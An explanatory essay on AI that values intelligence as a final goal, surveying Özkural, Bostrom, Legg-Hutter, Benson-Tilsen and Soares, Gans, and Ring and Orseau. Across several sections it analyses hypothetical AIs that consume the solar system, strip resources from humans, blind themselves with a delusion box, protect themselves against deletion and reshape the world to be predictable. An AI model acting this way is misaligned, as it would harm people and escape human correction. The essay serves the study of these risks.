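# Intelligence as an AI's Final Goal: Whether an Intelligence Explosion Can Be an End in Itself, and What It Would Consume

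## What would it mean for an AI to want intelligence for its own sake?

In *Godseed*, the AI researcher Eray Özkural (2014) asked, "Could the intelligence explosion be an end in itself?" An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. In the usual account, the AI has a goal such as winning at chess, and more intelligence is useful because it helps the AI reach that goal. Özkural's question concerns an AI whose only goal is more intelligence.

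Özkural examined eleven simple goals that a designer might give to an AI far more capable than any human, to see whether any goal not derived from human culture would turn out well for everyone. One was "maximize intelligence", which he rejected as a terrible waste of resources. An AI with only this goal is an *intelligence maximiser*. It "wants" intelligence in the sense that it ranks possible outcomes by how much intelligence they contain and picks its actions accordingly, which doesn't imply that it has feelings.

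### Ends and means

Decision theorists distinguish a *terminal goal*, or final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it wants because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun as an example of something people want for itself, and plastic as an example of something they make only because it is useful. People would stop making plastic if it stopped being useful, but they would still want fun if they learned that it led to nothing else.

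The same thing can be an end for one agent and a means for another. Most people value their own survival for its own sake, but a coffee-fetching robot might value its survival only because it can't deliver coffee if it is destroyed. So nearly everyone who writes about advanced AI treats intelligence as a means, but that leaves open whether some AI could have it as an end.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes this passage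 as the basic statement of the argument. Good saw the explosion as a means to a human end. He believed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make.

AI improvement becomes an explosion through repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a chain in which AI 1 builds AI 2, AI 2 builds AI 3, and so on, whether each system edits its own files or builds a successor from scratch. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI systems enlarge the effective number of researchers, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems.

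Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on how fast intelligence must grow. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, requires only a rapid rise to far beyond the human level, and reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for the infinite case, and adds that Good's conclusion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. Özkural's question assumes only an explosion in Hutter's looser sense.

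Hutter also separates intelligence from speed, using an older argument. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AIs running on those computers take over improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. In theory, this speed explosion fits infinitely many doublings into four years. If the AIs and everything around them sped up together, those inside would be no cleverer and would notice only that the outside world had slowed down.

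### Why intelligence is usually a means

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will want the same means. Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives", or tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which accompanied the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as its running example. If the robot improves its algorithms or how fast it learns, it will play better from then on, so even a robot whose only goal is chess has a strong reason to rewrite itself.

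The philosopher Nick Bostrom words the claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel, whereas people fill out tax returns for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it.

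Of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, cognitive enhancement is the one that matters for an intelligence maximiser, but he qualifies it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence, and thinking takes time and storage. As a means, intelligence is worth the resources it takes only while the agent has a use for it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

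Formal decision theory treats information the same way. Bostrom explains that in the standard models, a piece of information is worth only as much as it improves the agent's decisions, so information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. He notes that these models assume knowledge has no value for its own sake. That assumption is false for an agent that wants knowledge as an end, so the models give the wrong value for information.

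Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* implies that an AI could want intelligence for its own sake. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a highly intelligent AI whose sole purpose is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, without any sense of which ends are reasonable. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give an AI a particular goal.

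Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for very long, because its goal concerns its own position on the intelligence axis. The intelligence maximiser's goal also concerns its position on that axis, but pushes it upward.

### Three things that "maximise intelligence" could mean

A maximiser needs something to count. This is harder to specify for intelligence than for paperclips, because at least three different quantities could reasonably be called intelligence.

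One of them is success at goals of many kinds. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, and π is the agent being tested. An agent can be anything that takes a history of observations and rewards and outputs an action. The other terms are defined below.

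- μ is a single environment. It is a world and a task in one, because the environment also hands out rewards, and the rewards settle what counts as doing well.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate, chance included, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no short program.
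- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

The big sigma stands for the sum, over every environment in E, of weight times expected reward. If E had only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that collects the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one would score 1/32, or about 0.03, while a generalist that collects half the reward in each would score about 0.08. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a very low score because it excels at one fairly complex game and can do nothing else.

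Scores lie between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, but researchers still use the measure as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses it to explain what it means for one system to be more generally intelligent than another, without trying to calculate it.

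An AI with Υ as its terminal goal would want something rather odd. Its score depends only on which actions it takes after which histories, so running the same program on a faster computer would leave the score unchanged if its choices stayed the same. Υ measures ability across infinitely many environments, almost none of which the AI will ever encounter. The AI could raise its score only by becoming an agent that would win more games, not by winning an actual one.

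Özkural defined intelligence more narrowly, writing that "Intelligence is merely to predict well". On that reading, the AI wants to be right about what it will observe next. The ideal of good prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how to forecast a sequence without knowing anything in advance about its source. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds on his method. The method considers every computer program that might be producing the data, with each program representing one way the world could be. It gives each program a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of length, an assignment called the *universal prior*. When data arrive, it drops the programs that predicted them incorrectly and forecasts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

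An example from Legg and Hutter shows why the prior is necessary. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Both rules fit the first four numbers equally well. The universal prior gives far more weight to 10 because "add two each time" is a much shorter program. Hutter reports a guarantee that if the data come from any rule a computer could calculate, the method's predictions rapidly converge to those of the true rule. However, the universal prior, like K, cannot be computed exactly, so practical predictors can only approximate it.

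The Legg-Hutter formula uses the halving rule to set how much each environment counts toward an agent's score, while Solomonoff's method uses it to set what an agent believes before seeing any evidence.

Prediction contributes to success, and Hutter developed AIXI by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor. But an agent can succeed without predicting well. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with intricate relationships between the agent's actions and observations, in which the reward is always at its maximum. Every agent succeeds perfectly there, even one that does nothing, though hardly any agent could predict its next observation.

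The remaining candidate is knowledge about the world. Özkural lists this as a separate goal, "maximize wisdom", and describes an AI that tries to hold as much truthful information as it can. The label is a little misleading, because wisdom ordinarily includes good judgement about which ends to pursue and how far, and his goal mentions only information. The goal is also ambiguous, because knowledge can mean a store of recorded facts or having narrowed down which of the many possible worlds is the actual one.

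Legg and Hutter considered a 1921 definition that equated intelligence with knowledge and the capacity for it. They objected that a library might then count as intelligent, and they required that an agent be able to use what it knows for some purpose. An AI that wants knowledge for its own sake wants it whether or not it can use it. Knowledge is also different from accurate prediction. Someone who has established that a coin is fair has nothing more to learn about its bias but still predicts only half the tosses correctly, while someone watching a clock can predict every tick without learning anything.

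### Its own intelligence or the world's

Each of these goals can be about the AI alone or about everyone. The unqualified term *intelligence maximiser* means an AI that wants more intelligence of its own. A different AI might want the total amount of intelligence in the world to grow. Özkural similarly distinguishes selfish goals, such as gathering wisdom into a single galaxy-sized intellect, from selfless ones, such as trying to build a fair society whose members attain wisdom together.

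Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, although a large organisation of copies could be collectively much more capable. Hutter similarly thinks that if a simulated society spends all its extra computing power on new members, each member's intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole might undergo an intelligence explosion if it is regarded as a single super-organism, but he is unsure. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

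"Total" also needs a rule for combining scores. Suppose a thousand identical AIs each have a Legg-Hutter score of 0.3. If the total is the sum of their scores, it is 300, every new copy raises it, and another thousand copies would double it. If the total is the score of the whole group as one agent, it can never exceed 1, and another thousand copies may add almost nothing.

Different versions of the goal lead to different behaviour, even in the same environment. In the tangled environment described earlier, where every action earns the full reward, an AI that wants a higher Legg-Hutter score gains nothing from that reward and has a reason to work on its own program instead. An AI that wants correct predictions will favour whatever makes the next observation easiest to predict. An AI that wants knowledge has most to gain from the parts of the environment it cannot yet explain.

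## Why might an intelligence maximiser use up everything it can reach?

Özkural wrote *Godseed* as an alternative to "friendly AI", the project of building advanced AI around human values. He thought the project put too much faith in humanity. People might have an obedient AI spend its powers on luxury homes and sports cars, and corrupt people would soon exploit it. He looked instead for goals that any civilised species could accept. Özkural tried to put the safest of his eleven candidates first:

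1. Preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. The AI might seed barren planets, but it might also kill many people to protect the Earth's biosphere.
2. Maximise the number of free minds. It might create huge numbers of identical small minds, or so many rival cultures that they exhaust their resources.
3. Maximise intelligence.
4. Maximise wisdom, by which he meant truthful information.
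5. Maximise energy production. It would turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace.
6. Have the motives of a human being. It could turn out like Gandhi or like Hitler.
7. Seek pleasure as an animal does. It would lie, steal and murder to get it.
8. Speed up evolution, in the hope that cooperation wins out over theft and war.
9. Survive for as long as possible. It would treat every other intelligent being as a threat.
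10. Maximise control over the physical universe. It would hack into every system and every species.
11. Maximise its own capital. It would wage wars and subvert governments for profit.

His short entry on intelligence describes an AI that would improve itself, think and expand without end. With no regard for life, it would use up all the matter and energy in the solar system and then spread outwards "like a cancer", solely to make better predictions. He also saw it as an idealised scientist, because it would value general theories that improve predictions in many fields at once.

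Third place out of eleven is oddly high for a goal that might lead an AI to use up everything it can reach. Özkural conceded in his conclusion that he had failed to rank the goals from benevolent to malevolent, and that none was purely good or purely evil. He suggested mixed goals and resource limits as remedies.

Özkural's verdict closely resembles an argument he later rejected, Bostrom's *paperclip maximiser*. In that scenario, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. The 2014 abstract of *Godseed* took it as known that harmless-looking goals can produce dangerous drives. In the October 2016 revision, Özkural called the assumptions behind the paperclip scenario unlikely, but he kept his warning about maximising intelligence.

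These positions are compatible only if the warning is conditional. Özkural deliberately ignored how his AIs became so intelligent, so he was describing what such an AI would do if it existed. The paperclip argument is also about what a very powerful AI would do. Doubts about whether any AI could become that powerful count equally against both, and they give no reason to think that an intelligence maximiser would use up the solar system but a paperclip maker would not.

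### What the argument assumes

Özkural did not set out his reasoning step by step, but the conclusion follows from four premises:

- The goal has no upper limit, so the AI never has enough intelligence.
- More matter and energy always add some intelligence, even after the AI has paid the cost of collecting them.
- Nothing else has value to the AI, so it has no reason to leave anything alone.
- Nothing stops it, whether people, other AIs or its own caution.

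Whether the goal has an upper limit depends on what the AI counts. A Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1, but an AI maximising it would still prefer 0.991 to 0.99, so the ceiling alone wouldn't stop it from seeking more. An AI that wants correct predictions might run out of things to gain. If it observes only a clock and predicts every tick, extra hardware can't improve its record. Researchers can test this premise with formal models of agents that seek prediction or knowledge.

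Whether more resources always add intelligence is a question for physics and engineering, and they don't automatically raise a Legg-Hutter score, which speed alone can't increase. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, identifies the key issue for an intelligence explosion as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Shrinking returns alone wouldn't end the expansion, because an AI that values only intelligence will collect another tonne of rock as long as the tonne adds more intelligence than the effort of collecting it uses up.

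An intelligence maximiser values only intelligence by definition, so the open question about that premise is whether any real AI would have such a simple goal. Özkural simply assumed that nothing would stop the AI, which is the premise that most needs an argument.

### Computing as a means and as an end

It may seem to matter little whether an AI wants intelligence as an end or as a means. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI might want to get larger or smarter as a terminal preference, but would want to improve itself anyway to achieve its other goals.

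A small calculation shows what the difference comes to. Suppose that an AI has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into either computers or paperclip factories. If it puts *c* units into computing, its intelligence is the square root of *c*. A more intelligent AI runs its factories better, so its output of paperclips is

$$\sqrt{c}\,(100 - c)$$

Moving a unit from factories to computers makes the AI more intelligent but leaves it with fewer factories to run. For a paperclip maker, the gain and the loss balance when *c* is 100/3, so it puts a third of its resources into computers, while an intelligence maximiser puts in all of them. The table shows how each would allocate 100 units and 200 units.

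| AI and resources | Computing | Factories | Intelligence | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker, 100 units | 33 | 67 | 5.8 | 385 |
| Paperclip maker, 200 units | 67 | 133 | 8.2 | 1,089 |
| Intelligence maximiser, 100 units | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Intelligence maximiser, 200 units | 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

Both AIs do better with 200 units of resources than with 100, and better still with 300. Either will take more if it can do so safely. The goal determines what the AI turns resources into, but not whether it seeks more.

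The two AIs may treat risky gains differently. Suppose that each can fight for another 100 units, with an even chance of doubling its resources or losing them all, and that it chooses the option with the higher average result. The paperclip maker fights because its average would be 544, half of 1,089, which is more than the 385 it gets by not fighting. The intelligence maximiser declines because its average would be about 7, half of 14.1, which is less than the 10 it gets by not fighting. It would fight only if its chance of winning were above 71%, compared with 35% for the paperclip maker. These figures assume that intelligence grows with the square root of computing, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If that is roughly right, an intelligence maximiser would be more cautious than a paperclip maker.

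The example also leaves out time. The forum post *Prediction: any uncontrollable AI will turn earth into a giant computer* considers an AI that wants as many squiggles as possible. Such an AI would improve its own intelligence first, because better technology would let it turn far more of the universe into squiggles, and because an unknown rival might otherwise outsmart it. More intelligence could keep helping for millions or billions of years. Until it stopped helping, the AI would make few squiggles or none, and would look just like an intelligence maximiser.

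Readers of the post raised two good objections. The first was that an AI might care less about the distant future than about the near future, and so start making squiggles sooner. The post's author accepted that the argument may then fail in some cases. The second was that intelligence has limited use. For example, no AI is clever enough to beat a chess master if it gives away enough pieces at the start. Once the AI knew everything that mattered for making squiggles, this reader argued, it would turn the Earth into a factory. Neither objection applies to an intelligence maximiser, because it has no later project to start and doesn't need its intelligence to be useful.

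A paperclip maker might need a lot of intelligence even after it started production. *Paperclips can't fight back* argues that paperclips can't respond to new threats, so the AI would have to station minds among them. A single distant brain would often react too late because signals can't travel faster than light. The amount of matter the AI turned into minds would depend on how often new dangers appeared and how quickly it had to respond. In a universe full of rivals, it might build rather similar things to an intelligence maximiser, but in an empty one it could turn most of its matter into paperclips.

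### Minsky's Riemann machine

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's well-known speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In the version described in *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and wipes out humanity in the process.

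The Riemann hypothesis, the problem Minsky chose, turned out to need far less than a planet's worth of computing. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities behind the proof checker Lean and its library Mathlib have verified the proof.

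Minsky made the more general point that an AI with a hard problem, and the power to take what it likes, has a reason to take more matter until the problem is solved. A proof would normally let it stop, but Bostrom doubts that even a limited goal would reliably do so. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) describes his example of an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might go on building computers to check. An intelligence maximiser would keep going even without such doubt, because its task has no end point.

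### When would an AI leave something alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to answer this question, in which the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. More resources open up more actions, and some actions yield further resources. The AI assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and picks the plan with the highest total.

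The AI is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there can change the total, but it may still go there for resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that may need resources to start but eventually returns them and produces more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a "cheap lunch" in a region the AI doesn't care about would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. Caring a little about the region isn't enough to prevent this. For example, if the region's best and worst states differ in value by 5 points, the AI still takes the resources there if they would add more than 5 points elsewhere.

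In their example, the Bit Universe, the AI takes almost everything. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disordered matter. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it can give some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and the other regions start with enough 0s, it burns every cell in that region or all but one, because the energy from each cell can create another 1 in a region that has weight.

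This model can represent an intelligence maximiser if the 1s stand for matter that does the AI's thinking. An AI that values only its own intelligence gives no weight to the region where people live, so it burns that region for energy. If the AI instead values intelligence wherever it occurs, the human region has weight too, and the 1s there can stand for human thinking. If all regions have equal weight, burning a 1 in the human region to make a 1 elsewhere gains nothing, so the AI has no reason to destroy existing minds.

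That protection is fragile, because it depends on the Bit Universe's exchange rate of one cell for one cell. If the matter in a human brain could support twice as much thinking in another form, the AI would convert it. The 0s are unprotected even at one for one, since the AI can always gain by burning one 0 to turn another into a 1. In the real world, the 0s would include farmland and oceans, which people need to survive.

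The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with plentiful resources elsewhere, the AI would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They note that people already extract a surplus from the biosphere with much cruder methods. They also argue that the AI would trade with people only while cooperation gained it more resources than force would.

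The model fits an intelligence maximiser less well than a paperclip maker because it places the AI outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes "intelligence enhancement" awkward to represent. An intelligence maximiser's goal is about the AI itself, so the theorems apply only if its own computer counts as one of the regions. The AI in the model also finds the best possible plan every time, so the theorems show what an AI would have reason to do, but not whether a real system with limited foresight would manage it.

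### Could the AI hold itself back?

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that a powerful AI might decide not to seize everything. In his model, a stronger agent can take all of a weaker agent's resources. An AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything. But a newly built paperclip maker starts with no strength, so it has to acquire some.

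Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in power. A paperclip-making AI then has the same problem with its specialist that people have with AI. The specialist has a different goal and becomes stronger than its maker, so it would take its maker's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. A paperclip-making AI that foresees this never switches the specialist on, because it would rather have some paperclips than none.

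The AI that Gans describes would still switch on research AIs, because they don't gather power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that such an AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade, and that its existence would leave people no worse off. If the same applied to an intelligence maximiser, it could keep improving through research but would have to buy its hardware.

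Gans doubts that the AI could avoid the problem by building a specialist that hands over whatever it seizes. The specialist could never be sure that its work was finished, and being switched off might be irreversible, so it would have a reason to keep gathering power in case its maker needed more.

The weak point in Gans's argument is the assumption that self-improvement requires separate AIs. He defends it by appeal to the division of labour, since specialists learn faster than generalists. But an AI that avoided building specialists because they might threaten it could still gather power itself, only more slowly. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI can keep its original goal while it learns, and he leaves open whether it can.

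Even if his assumptions hold, the restraint depends on what the AI values. Suppose that the world contains 100 units of resources and that an AI has acquired 10 of them by trade. If it switches on a power specialist, the specialist takes all 100 and puts a third of them into computing. With the square-root rule from before, the choice looks like this:

- A paperclip maker gets about 12 paperclips if it holds back and none if it doesn't, so it holds back.
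- An AI that values only its own intelligence scores 3.2 if it holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so it holds back too.
- An AI that wants the most intelligent mind in existence to be as intelligent as possible compares its own 3.2 with the specialist's 5.8. It switches the specialist on, unless people or other AIs already do better than 5.8.

An AI that wanted the largest total would also have to count the intelligence of the people who lost their resources. It would hold back if that added up to more than 2.6 on the same scale (5.8 minus 3.2). It would have to consider, too, whether the specialist would stay intelligent. With no rivals left, a power seeker might have little use for its mind and get rid of part of it, like Bostrom's sea squirt.

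An AI that counts its successors as itself also has less reason for restraint, since a cleverer successor is what it wants. The same would be true of spreading through space. A reader of *Paperclips can't fight back* objected that a paperclip maker would first have to make sure its distant offspring kept its goal through every unexpected event, or it would have given away its resources for nothing. An AI that values any intelligence could let its offspring want whatever they liked, as long as they remained intelligent.

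## Would an AI that wants only to predict well expand, or shut out the world?

Özkural's warning about maximising intelligence depends on equating intelligence with good prediction. Özkural took his basic model of a prediction-maximising AI from Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that such an agent, if it could control what it observes, would feed itself something dull and predictable and ignore everything else. Özkural imagined an AI spreading through the solar system, but this one might just watch a blank screen.

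### How the agent chooses

Ring and Orseau's agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the record of everything so far is the agent's *history*. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it weighs up the possible ones much as Solomonoff's method does. Two equations then tell it how to value an action and a history:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

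$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

- h is a history, ha is the same history with one more action, and hao also includes the observation that follows.
- ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to observing o after that action.
- u(h) is the score for the latest step, between 0 and 1.
- w is the weight of that step. For an agent that seeks prediction, it is 1 for a fixed number of future steps, the agent's *horizon*, and 0 after that.

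The value of an action is the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories that might follow it. The value of a history is the score at its latest step plus the value of the best next action. Because each value depends on the other, the agent plans to its horizon before it takes the action with the highest value.

Ring and Orseau used this rule for several kinds of agent that differ only in their scores and horizons. The *prediction-seeking agent* scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead. If it stayed where it is, it would predict six of the ten observations correctly. Moving somewhere quieter would make it get one prediction wrong but the other nine right, so it moves.

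The agent always predicts whatever it considers most probable, using a method such as Solomonoff's. It can't raise its score by guessing more cleverly, only by choosing actions that lead to observations that are easier to predict. Ring and Orseau also gave it unlimited computing power, so it lacks one of the main reasons a real AI might expand, which is to get more computers.

### The delusion box

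A *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs before it receives them. For a robot, it could be a hand over the camera or a patch to the software that reads the camera. Ring and Orseau thought an intelligent agent would probably find such a shortcut, because it has a lot of control over its immediate surroundings. In their model, each action has one part that acts on the outside world and another that is a program the box applies to the input that comes back. At first the box passes all input through unchanged, and the agent has to discover by exploring that the box can alter it.

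The box is attractive because the agent can make many errors while learning about the world. The agent predicts anything it considers more than 50% likely, so it makes an error only when it observes something it considered at most 50% likely. Each error therefore rules out possible worlds that held at least half of the remaining probability, which at least doubles the true world's share. If the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal prior gives it a starting probability of 2 to the power of minus 1,000. Its share can double at most 1,000 times before reaching 100%, so the agent can make up to about 1,000 errors while learning this world, compared with about 20 for a 20-bit world.

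"There is a box here" is a much simpler fact than a full description of the world. If stating it takes 20 bits, the agent may come to believe it after about 20 errors, and would make hundreds more if it kept studying the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent puts more than half of its belief in worlds with a box, it will immediately program the box to produce a predictable sequence, such as an endless row of zeros. It will then no longer see the real world, where it might have made mistakes.

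The 50% threshold is only approximate. Ring and Orseau calculated it more carefully for an agent that seeks reward, assuming the worst case, in which trying to use a box that doesn't exist earns nothing and carrying on as normal would have earned the maximum. If the agent's average reward without the box is r, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. By the same calculation, a predictor that is right 80% of the time might wait until it was 83% sure. If the box was real, more evidence would soon take the agent past either figure, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

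Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. For example, errors also rule out some of the worlds that contain a box, so the figure of 20 errors is only a rough guide. They thought that a reward-seeking agent and an agent with a fixed goal would use the box too, and that only a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it constantly.

The prediction-seeking agent chooses the box because it counts correct predictions, and a thousand correct predictions of zeros count as much as a thousand about the stock market. Özkural's AI tries to increase its "predictive power", which could instead mean an ability to predict difficult things. Designers could score that ability across all computable worlds, as Legg and Hutter score an agent's success. The box would then be useless, because watching zeros doesn't make an agent better at predicting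 worlds it isn't in. But Özkural's own definition of intelligence fits Ring and Orseau's agent at least as well as it fits an agent scored this way.

### An agent that can die

An immortal agent has nothing to lose by shutting out the world. Orseau and Ring's first paper let the environment read the agent's code and introduced the *Simpleton Gambit*. An entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong describes it as an offer of an extremely high reward if the agent gives up its ability to choose any further actions. An agent that only maximises its reward would accept, even though it would become stupid, if the offer exceeded what it could get by doing anything else.

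In the second paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so something outside could destroy the agent while it watched its zeros. For comparison, they defined a *survival agent*, which scores a point for every step on which its original code is intact. It can be so cautious that it never again tries an action that once led the environment to delete its code for a single step, even if the danger has passed.

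Ring and Orseau then looked at a simple case in which the prediction-seeking agent can either stay as it is or become a simpleton that leaves the box open. If it stays as it is, it can supply itself with correct predictions indefinitely. As a simpleton, it would face the raw observations of a complex world and make many errors for a long time. Its best plan is never to change, which is also the survival agent's best plan, and they conclude that the two agents would behave similarly.

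A prediction-seeking agent would behave differently from a reward-seeking one because it can't see threats while it deludes itself. A reward-seeking agent can alter its reward and leave its other inputs alone, so it can keep watching for danger, whereas a prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees. It needs information about threats to live longer, but getting that information means making prediction errors, which Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". They suggest that an agent with a fixed goal might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the delusion box. A prediction-seeking agent could do the same.

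Eliminating threats might take a lot of resources. If the agent's chance of destruction at each step is p, it can expect about 1/p correct predictions inside the box, so halving p doubles that number. At a risk of one in 1,000, it expects about 1,000 correct predictions. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending 500 steps building a shelter, but would get every prediction wrong while it worked. It would have a 61% chance of surviving to finish the shelter and could then expect 2,000 correct predictions, for an average of about 1,200. This is more than it expects without the shelter, so it would build, even if the work took up to about 690 steps.

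Once the risk is down to one in 2,000, halving it again would double the score again, so an agent with no horizon would always want more protection if more were possible. An agent that counts only the next 100 steps gains much less from protection. It expects 95 correct predictions at a risk of one in 1,000 and 98 at one in 2,000, so if building a shelter caused five errors, it wouldn't be worth doing. A prediction-seeking agent that looks a billion steps ahead is much more dangerous than one that looks 100 steps ahead.

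Özkural imagined both outcomes for the survival-seeking AI on his list. It might use up whole galaxies to become immortal and then do nothing except maintain itself. But if it gave up on true immortality and had a star for energy, he thought it would probably be quite peaceful.

The agent might also decide that blindness isn't worth the risk. Every world in Ring and Orseau's model is a deterministic program, so an agent that never used the box would make only a limited number of errors. In a 1,000-bit world, it would make about 1,000 errors and then predict everything correctly, and it could still see danger coming. If seeing danger let it live 10,000 steps longer, it would do better without the box. But the real world takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and an agent might be destroyed long before it finished learning.

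Whether an AI that wants to predict well also wants to survive depends on how its designers score its predictions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find that rescaling the rewards of an agent like AIXI can turn it from suicidal to self-preserving. If a dead agent scores 0 at every step, a living agent that scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error can never do worse than a dead one. But if a correct prediction scores 0 and an error scores -1, a dead agent does as well as a perfect predictor and better than one that makes mistakes. An agent therefore has a reason to protect itself if its goal is to make as many correct predictions as possible, but not if its goal is to make as few errors as possible, even though the two goals sound the same.

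### Making the world easier to predict

An AI could also make its observations easier to predict by changing the world they come from. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), as described in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a forecasting system meant to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. It also nudges the world to become more legible and predictable, and the story compares the result to the boot stamping on a human face forever in George Orwell's *1984*.

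A forecast can cause what it predicts. If a shop forecasts that it will sell 100 loaves and orders only 100, it will sell exactly 100 even if 200 customers each want one. The forecast is accurate, but the shop loses half its possible sales. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning about an epidemic leads people to take precautions. An AI that wanted to be right would favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

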